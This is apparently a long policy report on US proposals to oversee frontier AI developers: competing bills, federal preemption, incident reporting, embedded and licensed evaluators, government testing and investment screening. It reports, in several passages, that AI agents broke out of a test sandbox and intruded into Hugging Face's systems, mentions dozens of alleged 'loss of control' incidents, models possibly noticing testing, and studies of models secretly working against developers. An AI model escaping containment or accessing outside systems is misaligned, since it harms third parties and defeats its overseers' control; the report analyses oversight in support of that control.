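The bills differ most on models that a company has built but not released. Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing to train a model and has not yet sold access to it. The Kill Switch Act has three tests for such a case:

- the computing cost more than $100 million, so the model passes
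- the company offers the system to others, so the model fails
- the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, so the model fails

The act would not cover this model, although it could be the most capable in the world. Read literally, the revenue test would also exempt almost every new model until the year after its release, because it would have no revenue from the previous year. A court might count the revenue of the whole product line instead. The bill also requires Homeland Security to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so officials could close the gap if the courts allowed it.

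The bill's definition of an incident causes a second problem. It covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out, and the Hugging Face intrusion began inside a test. A company's lawyers would surely rely on the words "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. It does define red-teaming, as testing in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left the sandbox. Some exemption is sensible because developers need to provoke bad behavior to study it, but it should end when a test reaches someone else's computers.

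Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would review a model before its first release, so revenue would not matter. The review would apply only if this model counted as a "covered foundation model", which would depend partly on how the Commerce Department wrote its regulations. The NSA would then have 30 days, or 60 with the extension. The developer could still use the model internally for months before the review began, as OpenAI was doing with its prototype in July.

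The FRONTIER Act counts operations instead of dollars. If a chip that does 10^15 operations a second rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of that speed, $150 million buys 75 million hours of computing, or 2.7 × 10^11 seconds:

2.7 × 10^11 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.08 × 10^26 operations.

This is just over the threshold of 10^26 operations. At $2.50 an hour, the same money would buy 8.6 × 10^25, and the act would not apply. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold later but not lower it, so developers who learn to build dangerous models with less computing could stay below it permanently.

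Of these three bills, only the FRONTIER Act deals directly with what went wrong at OpenAI. If the model is over the threshold, the act would apply to it before release. The developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if only its own staff used the model. Large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the largest would need a licensed independent verification organization to assess those risks.

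### What the election changed

On November 3 Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AI had become an election issue, though voters were not thinking mainly about escaped agents. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the poll asked about the two together, it doesn't show how many voters wanted a testing law. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, which people dislike because they use electricity and water.

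The new majority can decide which bills get a hearing and can force companies and officials to hand over documents. On November 18 House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest leadership post. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat. A new AI safety caucus, led by two Democrats and the Republican Moran, had more than two dozen members and planned to gather facts quickly after an incident.

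But a bill that only Democrats support would probably fail. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Trump can veto any bill that passes. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

### A floor or a ceiling

The hardest question between the parties is whether a federal law should replace state laws. The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages that Trahan and her Republican cosponsor, Jay Obernolte of California, published in June. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. FedScoop quoted Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, as saying that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China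 through a patchwork of fifty different state laws".

The House Democrats' commission on AI, led by Lieu, Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee, did not support the draft, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that some senior Republicans thought the preemption was too narrow, while Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the election. Some safety advocates thought that starting to build a federal system right away was worth three years without new state laws. Others feared that states would lose the power to tighten their rules, and that Congress, which had not yet passed any, would not tighten federal ones.

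The version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Lawyers could argue about whether "new" spares laws already in force. States could still protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and apply general laws. Their attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

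This would make the federal law a ceiling. Democrats wanted a floor, which states may exceed. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, a state could require reports within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling. Either kind of law could override California's weaker ordinary deadline of 15 days.

Companies are right that fifty reporting forms are a waste of time, and dozens of conflicting rules could seriously harm small firms. But the FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that can afford to train enormous models, and they have lawyers to handle those rules. A federal ceiling, which would stop states from passing stricter rules, also depends on Congress keeping its own law up to date, which it has rarely done with technology. A federal floor would let states go further, so one large state with a badly written rule could in practice set policy for the whole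 country.

The division is only partly along party lines. Byron Donalds, the leading Republican candidate for governor of Florida, disagreed with Trump on preemption. Lieu accepts that federal rules may replace state ones once Congress sets a reasonable standard. In November he asked companies whether they would rather have one set of federal rules or 50 sets of state rules, Broadband Breakfast reported.

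Trahan moved toward a floor vote after the election. Her outline of November 19 would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without him. Doing so would satisfy more Democrats, but she could lose the Republican votes that any bill needs in the Senate and the best chance of Trump's signature. The White House asked for broad preemption of state laws in its March framework, so Democrats may have to offer some in exchange for compulsory audits or testing.

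### The bills in December

None of the four bills had become law by early December. Any that are still not law when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

- The American AI Security Act had been before the House for less than a month. Gottheimer announced it on September 18 but did not formally introduce it until November 10. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee.
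- The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties in mid-November. Trahan had published an outline of her new version but no bill text by late that month.
- The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted the outgoing Congress to pass it and called it "a common sense idea".
- The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had not become law more than a year after its introduction, despite the senators' request for a vote.

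Republicans still controlled both houses in December, and members trying to add AI policy to the year-end defense bill were focusing on chip exports to China. But AP found some optimism about the next Congress. Nat Purser, whose research institute wants audits of every frontier developer, saw "real dealmaking potential" because the public was paying more attention and states had started passing their own laws.

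## Proposals to connect government with developers

Even if the next Congress passes one of these bills quickly, its rules won't take effect for months. Until then, officials will learn about frontier models mainly through arrangements that developers can end at any time. Proposals range from regular conversations between officials and developers to a national project that would build its own models. They differ in what information reaches the government, who can force a company to hand it over, who pays, and how the arrangement could fail.

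### Interviews, staff exchanges and threat intelligence

The least demanding proposal is for officials to interview a developer's researchers every few months about what their newest models can do, what has surprised them and what they expect next. Researchers may mention doubts in conversation that would never appear in a formal report, and the meetings would take only a few days of staff time on each side. But participation is voluntary, and a company can send lobbyists instead of engineers. Egan and colleagues want Congress to protect AI whistleblowers, which would help officials hear from people the company did not send.

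Staff exchanges pass on knowledge that is hard to write down. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law published on June 2, 2026, proposes temporary "tours of duty" in government for experienced researchers and engineers. On June 18, the Institute for Security and Technology published a critique of the blueprint under the same title.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that hardly anyone outside the leading companies has the skills CAISI needs, so people will move back and forth between the companies and the agency that tests their models. The paper calls for rules that OpenAI did not propose, which would require these people to recuse themselves from some decisions and wait before moving between the two. A recusal rule might also have let Collin Burns stay at CAISI, which he left after four days, by keeping him out of decisions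 about Anthropic.

AI companies and the government can share threat intelligence with each other, since companies see hackers using their models and the government knows more about foreign spies. Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, suggest that the government warn developers about foreign hacking attempts and help them vet international staff. Egan and colleagues want AI companies to join a planned center where operators of critical infrastructure would share warnings, and to rehearse incident response with officials. Anthropic (2026), in the *Advanced AI Framework* it published eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, asks for a channel for developers to report distillation attacks to the government and to each other.

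Companies may keep quiet about an attack that embarrasses them, and OpenAI wants legal certainty before it shares information about attacks with competitors. Officials also have trouble sharing what they know, because much of it is classified. Khan thinks getting this information to the people who need it could be harder than collecting it.

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began on November 19, plans to bring developers, technical experts and officials together to brief members after a serious incident. The founders also promise, in Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), to help members who do not sit on the committees responsible for AI. This could reduce the delays caused by dividing responsibility for AI among committees. The caucus includes the main House sponsors of the American AI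 Security Act, the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act. Smalley noted in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026) that seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans.

A caucus is an informal group without the power to issue subpoenas. If a company refuses to attend a briefing, the caucus has to ask a committee to demand the company's documents. The caucus also can't respond to an incident that nobody has disclosed.

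### Incident reporting

Under a reporting duty, companies would no longer choose whether to disclose incidents. Ten House members from both parties argued for one in a September letter to House leaders, saying that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. The lawsuit doesn't prove that number, but if it is even roughly right, the public had heard about only a small share of the incidents.

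Khan says a workable law has to settle which incidents count, how soon a company must report them, who receives the reports and how much stays confidential. Deciding which incidents count is the hardest. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents it covers.

OpenAI's blueprint covers incidents involving "deployed models". Anthropic would give developers 15 days to report any of these:

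- theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights
- harm from one of the catastrophic risks the law covers
- a loss of control that kills or injures someone
- a model's deception of its developer that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe, unless it happened in a test meant to provoke it

Both companies wrote their definitions in June, and neither definition clearly covers what happened in July. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype, and nobody was hurt. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model enters an outsider's computer without permission, even during a test.

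Incident reporting requires little beyond company paperwork and a government office to read it. But if the definition of an incident is too broad, officials will get hundreds of trivial reports, and if it is vague, company lawyers will read it narrowly. Anthropic proposes exempting the reports from public records laws, which would encourage companies to be frank but also stop outsiders from noticing a pattern that officials had missed. Egan and colleagues want a formal review after each serious incident, similar to federal investigations of plane crashes. None of this works well for open-weight models, because a developer usually can't see what people do with its published weights.

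### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator embedded in a company doesn't have to wait for a report. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised such access in September, and both companies then gave outsiders access, but on different terms.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Other evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that embedded evaluators should not have significant commercial ties to the companies they assess.

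On October 15 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. The company can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them. Another evaluator, SecureBio, however, is reviewing only one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's permission to publish.

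Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get teams of examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The comparison is also weak because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them.

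OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on November 16:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will study how well models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, concentrating on its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behavior.
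- Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's team of six has four months, under terms that the blogger thezvi describes in the commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

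Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged this limit in its own announcement. These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised.

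Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for mishandling company information, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining employees have a reason to be careful about talking to evaluators.

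Even limited access is better than a hurried investigation after an incident. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face intrusion had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, although they considered the agents' judgment much worse than a person's. But embedded evaluators only give officials published reports. No law entitles officials to the evidence behind those reports or stops a company from ending the arrangement.

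### Independent verification organizations

Independent verification organizations would do similar work under a government license, and the law would require developers to use one. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a market of this kind, in which the government would set the goals and companies would have to buy the services of a licensed private regulator. The FRONTIER Act includes a version of the idea.

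These organizations could do two jobs. The first is to audit whether a company follows its own safety plan. OpenAI wants large developers to have such an audit every year, covering their internal controls and governance too. Khan points out that a company could pass with a weak plan, or with a public report that leaves out something important, because the auditor checks only whether the company did what it had promised.

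The second job is to assess the danger itself. Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator would get the company's most capable models, its unredacted risk report and reasonable answers to its questions. It would publish its own view of the risk and say whether the company had hidden too much. OpenAI also wants certified assessors to study security, internal use of models and progress toward recursive self-improvement. This work is much more useful than the first job, but it takes scarcer skills, and there is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers.

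The license is supposed to ensure that an auditor is competent and independent, but the developer would usually choose and pay the auditor. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and the developer can look for the most lenient one, a practice Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping".

An organization can also lose its independence after it has been approved. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced a partnership in February 2025 to test models with the US AI Safety Institute. Four months later, Meta bought 49% of Scale. Another weakness of the partnership was that developers could decide whether to share their results with the government.

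The best evidence about conflicts of interest comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

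Anthropic proposes similar remedies, including an industry fund, government ratings of evaluators and random assignment in high-stakes cases. Evaluators would also disclose their investments and might have to wait before taking a job with a developer. However, Anthropic itself chose METR and Accenture, and the Accenture arrangement conflicts with its advice that evaluators should have no financial interest in the developer. The Gujarat results may also be hard to repeat with AI models, because anyone with the right instrument can measure a chimney's emissions, but two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

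Khan asks whether private auditors are necessary. Governments usually license them when there are too many companies for officials to inspect, but there are only about five frontier developers. Building a government team might be quicker than creating a new profession and then a system to supervise it. Private groups are still useful while CAISI is weak, and they can criticize the government as well as the companies.

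### Government testing and approval

Government testers avoid the worst conflict of interest because taxpayers pay them, and they can use classified information, but they still need enough time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that CAISI at first thought the two flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker. Its experts found a way to exploit them only after more work. A tester with less time might have reported that the product was safe.

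CAISI still depends on developers inviting it to test their models. In November 2025 Egan and colleagues suggested that the White House science office and CAISI draft a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, in case voluntary arrangements failed. Government testers can also come under political pressure, as CAISI did in 2026.

An approval authority would go further by barring companies from releasing a model until the government agreed. Drug companies must prove that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, and aircraft makers need a certificate for each new design. In both industries, the company must produce the evidence, and drug companies' fees pay for much of the review. Inspectors can still become too dependent on the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max, and two of the planes crashed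 in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | What happens after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | The developer | The developer or the evaluator's own donors | The evaluator can publish, within agreed limits |
| Verification organization | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer, or an industry fund | Depends on the law |
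| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | Officials recommend changes |
| Approval authority | The government | Taxpayers, company fees or both | The developer cannot release the model |

Approval works best when experts agree on what a product must do to pass. They know how much weight an aircraft wing must carry, but they have no comparable figure for a model that can write software and might notice that it is being tested. That is a reason to start by testing for a few dangers that can be measured fairly well, such as hacking. There is also reason to cover models that developers use internally, since an authority that acted only at release would have missed OpenAI's prototype.

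### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

In 2023 Altman told senators that the government might license powerful models. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint proposes a weaker requirement. Once CAISI had enough staff and skill, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

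Khan concludes that this "mandatory" evaluation would work more like advice and would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. A developer that ignored a warning might face bad publicity or a lawsuit, but neither would undo a catastrophe. Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI misses a deadline, instead of automatic permission. Khan acknowledges that OpenAI's approach has one advantage, which is that no single official could stop a company from publishing something the government disliked.

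Evaluators know what a model can do, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept, so it is reasonable to keep them from making the final decision. The problem is that OpenAI does not give anyone else the power to block a release either.

OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could cancel California's law in a day, but CAISI may need years to develop the tests that are supposed to replace it. In the meantime, developers might not have to follow either.

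Anthropic would let federal law override state laws only if it were at least as strong as the strictest measures in its framework. It also wants a way to "block or deter" the release of dangerous models. In one version, an agency could act only in four situations:

1. The developer had not completed the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
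3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, stop further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court first, except for temporary emergency orders. It also suggests barring the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. That would protect companies from a repeat of the June order against Anthropic, but government action would then depend on a private evaluator's opinion, making the evaluator's independence even more important.

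Khan compares Anthropic's plan to aviation regulation, but Anthropic presents the blocking powers as options and says governments could start with something lighter. Still, the two companies disagree about the most important power in either plan, so the industry has no single position on it for politicians to cite.

### The grand bargain and the defense coalition

Some proposals go beyond oversight and would have the government help developers in return for their cooperation. Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, who both worked on AI in the Biden White House, call their version a grand bargain. The government would admit more foreign scientists, protect companies from spies and make it easier to build power plants. Companies would help the military and intelligence agencies use AI, and help officials understand it.

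Each side needs something from the other. Buchanan and Collins cite Anthropic's estimate that American AI will require 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. They also cite a study that found 70% of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. Buchanan discloses that he advises Anthropic, so the energy estimate can't be treated as neutral.

The main objection is that the bargain gives the government a stake in the growth of companies it may have to restrain. The bargain also doesn't settle who decides how the military uses a model. Buchanan and Collins relied on the limits in Biden's 2024 memorandum to reassure companies. Within four months of their article, the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic over two limits in the company's contract. Trump replaced the memorandum in June.

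*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing a company's chatbot doesn't show what a hostile state could build with its own data and no safeguards. To find out, it proposes that the government have experts train dangerous models in secure facilities and then develop defenses against them. Companies would do most of the work, because Zelikow and colleagues do not expect any free country to match the companies' money and talent. In return, the companies could get long-term contracts, electricity, help with immigration and protection from attack.

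Zelikow and colleagues say the Defense Production Act would let the president force companies to take part, though they advise against relying on coercion. The legal claim is doubtful, because the section they cite is mostly about paying industry to expand. They also want evaluators to be separate from regulators so that companies can share secrets more freely.

The strongest objection is that the program would favor a few companies and make the government depend on their staying profitable. Zelikow and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest limits on how far favored companies can use government support to take over related businesses. The work is also dangerous because someone could steal a model that the government had trained to be harmful.

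The proposed program would be an alliance from the start, beginning with the American and British testing institutes and adding other countries carefully. Partners would share expertise, electricity and money. Many of the best researchers are foreigners, who may not want to work for a project that serves only the United States. A larger group of countries that supply chips and equipment could agree on export rules, and China might join some safety discussions.

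Allies have to trust that Washington will keep sharing its models. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain, the closest partner in the plan. Congress similarly cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets in 1946, even though British scientists had helped build the first atomic bomb, and full cooperation did not resume until 1958. An alliance on AI would need a written agreement on access that a president could not suspend at will.

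### A government project to build advanced AI

The most ambitious proposal is for the state to lead the development of advanced AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence before China. Companies would get long-term contracts and priority for supplies. Because the government would be paying for the work, it could set the conditions, and officials would no longer have to ask developers what the leading model could do.

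Money is one obstacle to a government-led AI effort. Egan and colleagues report that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft expected to invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025. That is roughly ten times what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. Zelikow and colleagues think it is too early to decide whether governments should lead such an effort, and that governments should first learn to evaluate the dangers.

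The larger objection to a state project is that China would notice it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a rival might sabotage such a project to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage. The project would also give enormous power to whoever ran the government, and courts and Congress would find it hard to supervise because most of the work would be secret.

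### Capture, secrecy and small developers

In all of these designs except a state project, the government needs help from the companies it is supposed to check. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency starts to serve the industry it oversees, even without bribery. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, using data the developers provide. Khan observes that whoever defines this test decides in practice what counts as dangerous.

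Khan proposes letting companies contribute while CAISI publishes its methods, has independent experts check them and keeps the final say. Binding rules should also go through public comment. Public comment would slow the rules down, which matters when models change every few months, but an agency could issue temporary rules and replace them after hearing from the public.

Some secrecy is justified, but companies can also use it to hide bad results. Khan proposes that they give a regulator the complete report, so that an outsider could judge what they removed from the public version. The framework that officials and developers agreed on in August 2026 has no such check, and even its procedures are secret.

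Small developers worry that rules written for OpenAI will keep them from competing with it. Anthropic has proposed rules that would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. That protects startups, but it also exempts a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply. DeepSeek's V3, for example, was below the computing threshold. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make more sense. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would place the lightest requirements on companies that only use other people's models.

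The cost of testing could still be a problem for a company that has just become large enough for the rules to apply. If five developers evenly split the $84 million a year that IFP says CAISI needs, each would pay $16.8 million. That is about 3.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but about 0.03% for one that takes in $50 billion. A fee based on revenue would be fairer and would still keep the evaluators from depending on any single company's goodwill.

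OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that have not had a recognized safety evaluation. If CAISI tested the largest companies' models first, a smaller competitor could lose government customers while waiting for its evaluation. Anthropic's proposal to hold equally capable models to the same standards would help only if the law also gave every developer the same deadline.

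## Proposals to connect government with investors

A company needs investors to train a frontier model, long before it needs an evaluator. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) cites investor documents in which Anthropic expects to become profitable in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030. Until then, both companies depend on investors who could put their money elsewhere.

The study comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, and draws on dozens of confidential interviews with companies, investors and officials. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded it. Gertz and Kilcrease found that security specialists had given little attention to how AI companies make money. As a result, there is much less evidence on investors than on developers.

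### Release dates and foreign money

A developer can charge a high price for a new closed model for only a few months, until a better model and a free open-weight model about as good as the first appear. If that period lasts six months, a 30-day government review that competitors avoid could take up a sixth of it. Investors therefore have a reason to dislike delay even if they take the risks seriously. This is an inference from their incentives, as there is little public evidence of investors hurrying a particular release.

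Investors' influence on how companies are organized is better documented. When the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, it said it might reduce the amount to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure as a for-profit company by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October.

Investors can also warn the government, as Amazon did about the Fable 5 jailbreak, but officials had no regular channel for such warnings.

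Foreign investment is a separate concern because a developer that needs another billion dollars from a foreign government may hesitate to offend it, even if that government is a small shareholder with no access to technical information and so can't steal a model. In 2024 Anthropic refused to let Saudi investors buy a block of its shares, citing national security, CNBC reported. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that the company would now seek money from the Persian Gulf. He wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. Qatar's state investment fund took part in Anthropic's next funding round.

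### Which customers pay for safety

Gertz and Kilcrease argue that a developer's interest in safety depends partly on who its customers are. They distinguish four markets.

Businesses are cautious buyers. A power company could be sued if a model controlling its equipment fails, so it will pay for reliability. Many people in the industry expect businesses to become the largest market. If they do, developers might compete to prove that their models are safe. But businesses have trouble comparing models because developers write safety documents mainly for other specialists.

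Consumers care less. Someone who uses a free chatbot may worry about their own data, but has no reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital.

Governments want reliable products and would suffer some of the losses from a catastrophe. But they can also press a supplier to remove safeguards, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

In the fourth market, a company uses a model only for its own work, such as research or stock trading. No customer asks how safe the model is, and outsiders may not know it exists. Gertz and Kilcrease give the example of a biotechnology company that automates its experiments in secret and accidentally creates a dangerous pathogen.

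Competition also affects how much companies spend on safety. The study cites an estimate that safeguards use 5% to 16% of the computing needed to run a leading model. In a crowded market, a company may cut this spending if its rivals don't pay for safeguards. A monopoly could afford them, but the government might depend on it too much to regulate it. Gertz and Kilcrease think a handful of strong competitors is the most likely outcome and probably the easiest for officials to work with. They warn that the companies' investments in each other could spread one company's troubles to the rest. Nvidia, for example, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which also use its chips.

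The intrusions in July 2026, two months after the study appeared, support its warning about internal use but weaken its case for optimism about the business market. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, yet its agents broke into outside systems. Business customers want a product that works for them, which doesn't mean they want its developer to protect everyone else during tests. They also want models that program well, a skill that helps models find vulnerabilities.

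### Foreign stakes in American companies

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases that would give the buyer control of an American company. Since 2018 it has also been able to review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the buyer also gets something such as a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in important decisions. CFIUS can demand changes to a deal, and the president can block it or order the buyer to sell.

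In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had forced a fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company to sell its stake in Rain AI, a chip start-up that Sam Altman had backed. But a foreign fund that buys 3% of a developer and gets only financial reports would normally escape review. The law also defines critical technology largely through export-control lists. The Commerce Department abandoned its rule on exporting model weights in 2025, which makes it less clear when a developer's technology counts as critical.

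CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often it has examined AI developers' shareholders. In February 2026 the US Treasury Department published its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, which invited comments on how to speed up reviews. Faster reviews make sense for an allied pension fund that invests often, but officials would still need to ask what information a particular stake in a frontier developer would give the investor access to.

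### American stakes in Chinese companies

Outbound screening covers American investment abroad. Besides money, American investors can bring a Chinese developer contacts, recruits and management advice. Some members of Congress have worried about this since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. Biden ordered restrictions in August 2023, and the Treasury's rule took effect almost 17 months later, on January 2, 2025.

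The rule covers chips, quantum technology and AI. The US Treasury Department sorts investments in Chinese AI developers by what the company's system is for and how much computation went into training it:

| The Chinese company's AI system | What the American investor must do |
|---|---|
| Built only for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or intended for it | Stay out |
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if mainly on biological sequences | Stay out |
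| Designed partly for military, intelligence or surveillance use | Notify the Treasury |
| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Notify the Treasury |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notify the Treasury |
| Anything else | Nothing |

The upper threshold matches the EU's threshold for systemic risk. GPT-3, from 2020, would have exceeded the lower one. An investment that would otherwise need only a notice becomes illegal if the company is on certain government blacklists.

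### One investment, step by step

Suppose a California venture fund wants to pay $20 million for 4% of a private company in Shanghai whose language model writes advertisements. The fund has to work through the rule itself:

1. The fund is American, so the rule applies. It would also have to report a similar purchase by a foreign company it controlled.
2. The seller has its headquarters in China and develops an AI system.
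3. The fund is buying shares in a private company. If the company were listed on a stock exchange, the fund could buy ordinary shares there without telling anyone.
4. The company is on no blacklist, and its model has no military, surveillance or cyber purpose.
5. The model uses 50 billion parameters for each token and learned from 10 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 operations.

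That is between the lower and upper thresholds, so the fund may buy the shares without an official's approval but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal.

The fifth step is the hardest because the company may not want to reveal how it trained its model. The fund can't avoid the problem by not asking, since the rule also covers facts an investor had reason to know.

If the fund bought a note that converts into shares, it would also have to check the rule at the purchase and again at the conversion. If the company trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations in between, the fund could legally own the note but no longer be allowed to convert it.

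The model in this example took about as much computation as DeepSeek's V3, so based on computation alone, the rule would have required investors only to give notice of a stake in its developer. But DeepSeek began as a side project of a Chinese trading firm, and outbound screening has little effect on a company that doesn't need American money.

### The proposal to ban every AI stake

Congress put screening of outbound investment into law on December 18, 2025, in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act added Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba to the countries covered and let the Treasury set the technical limits.

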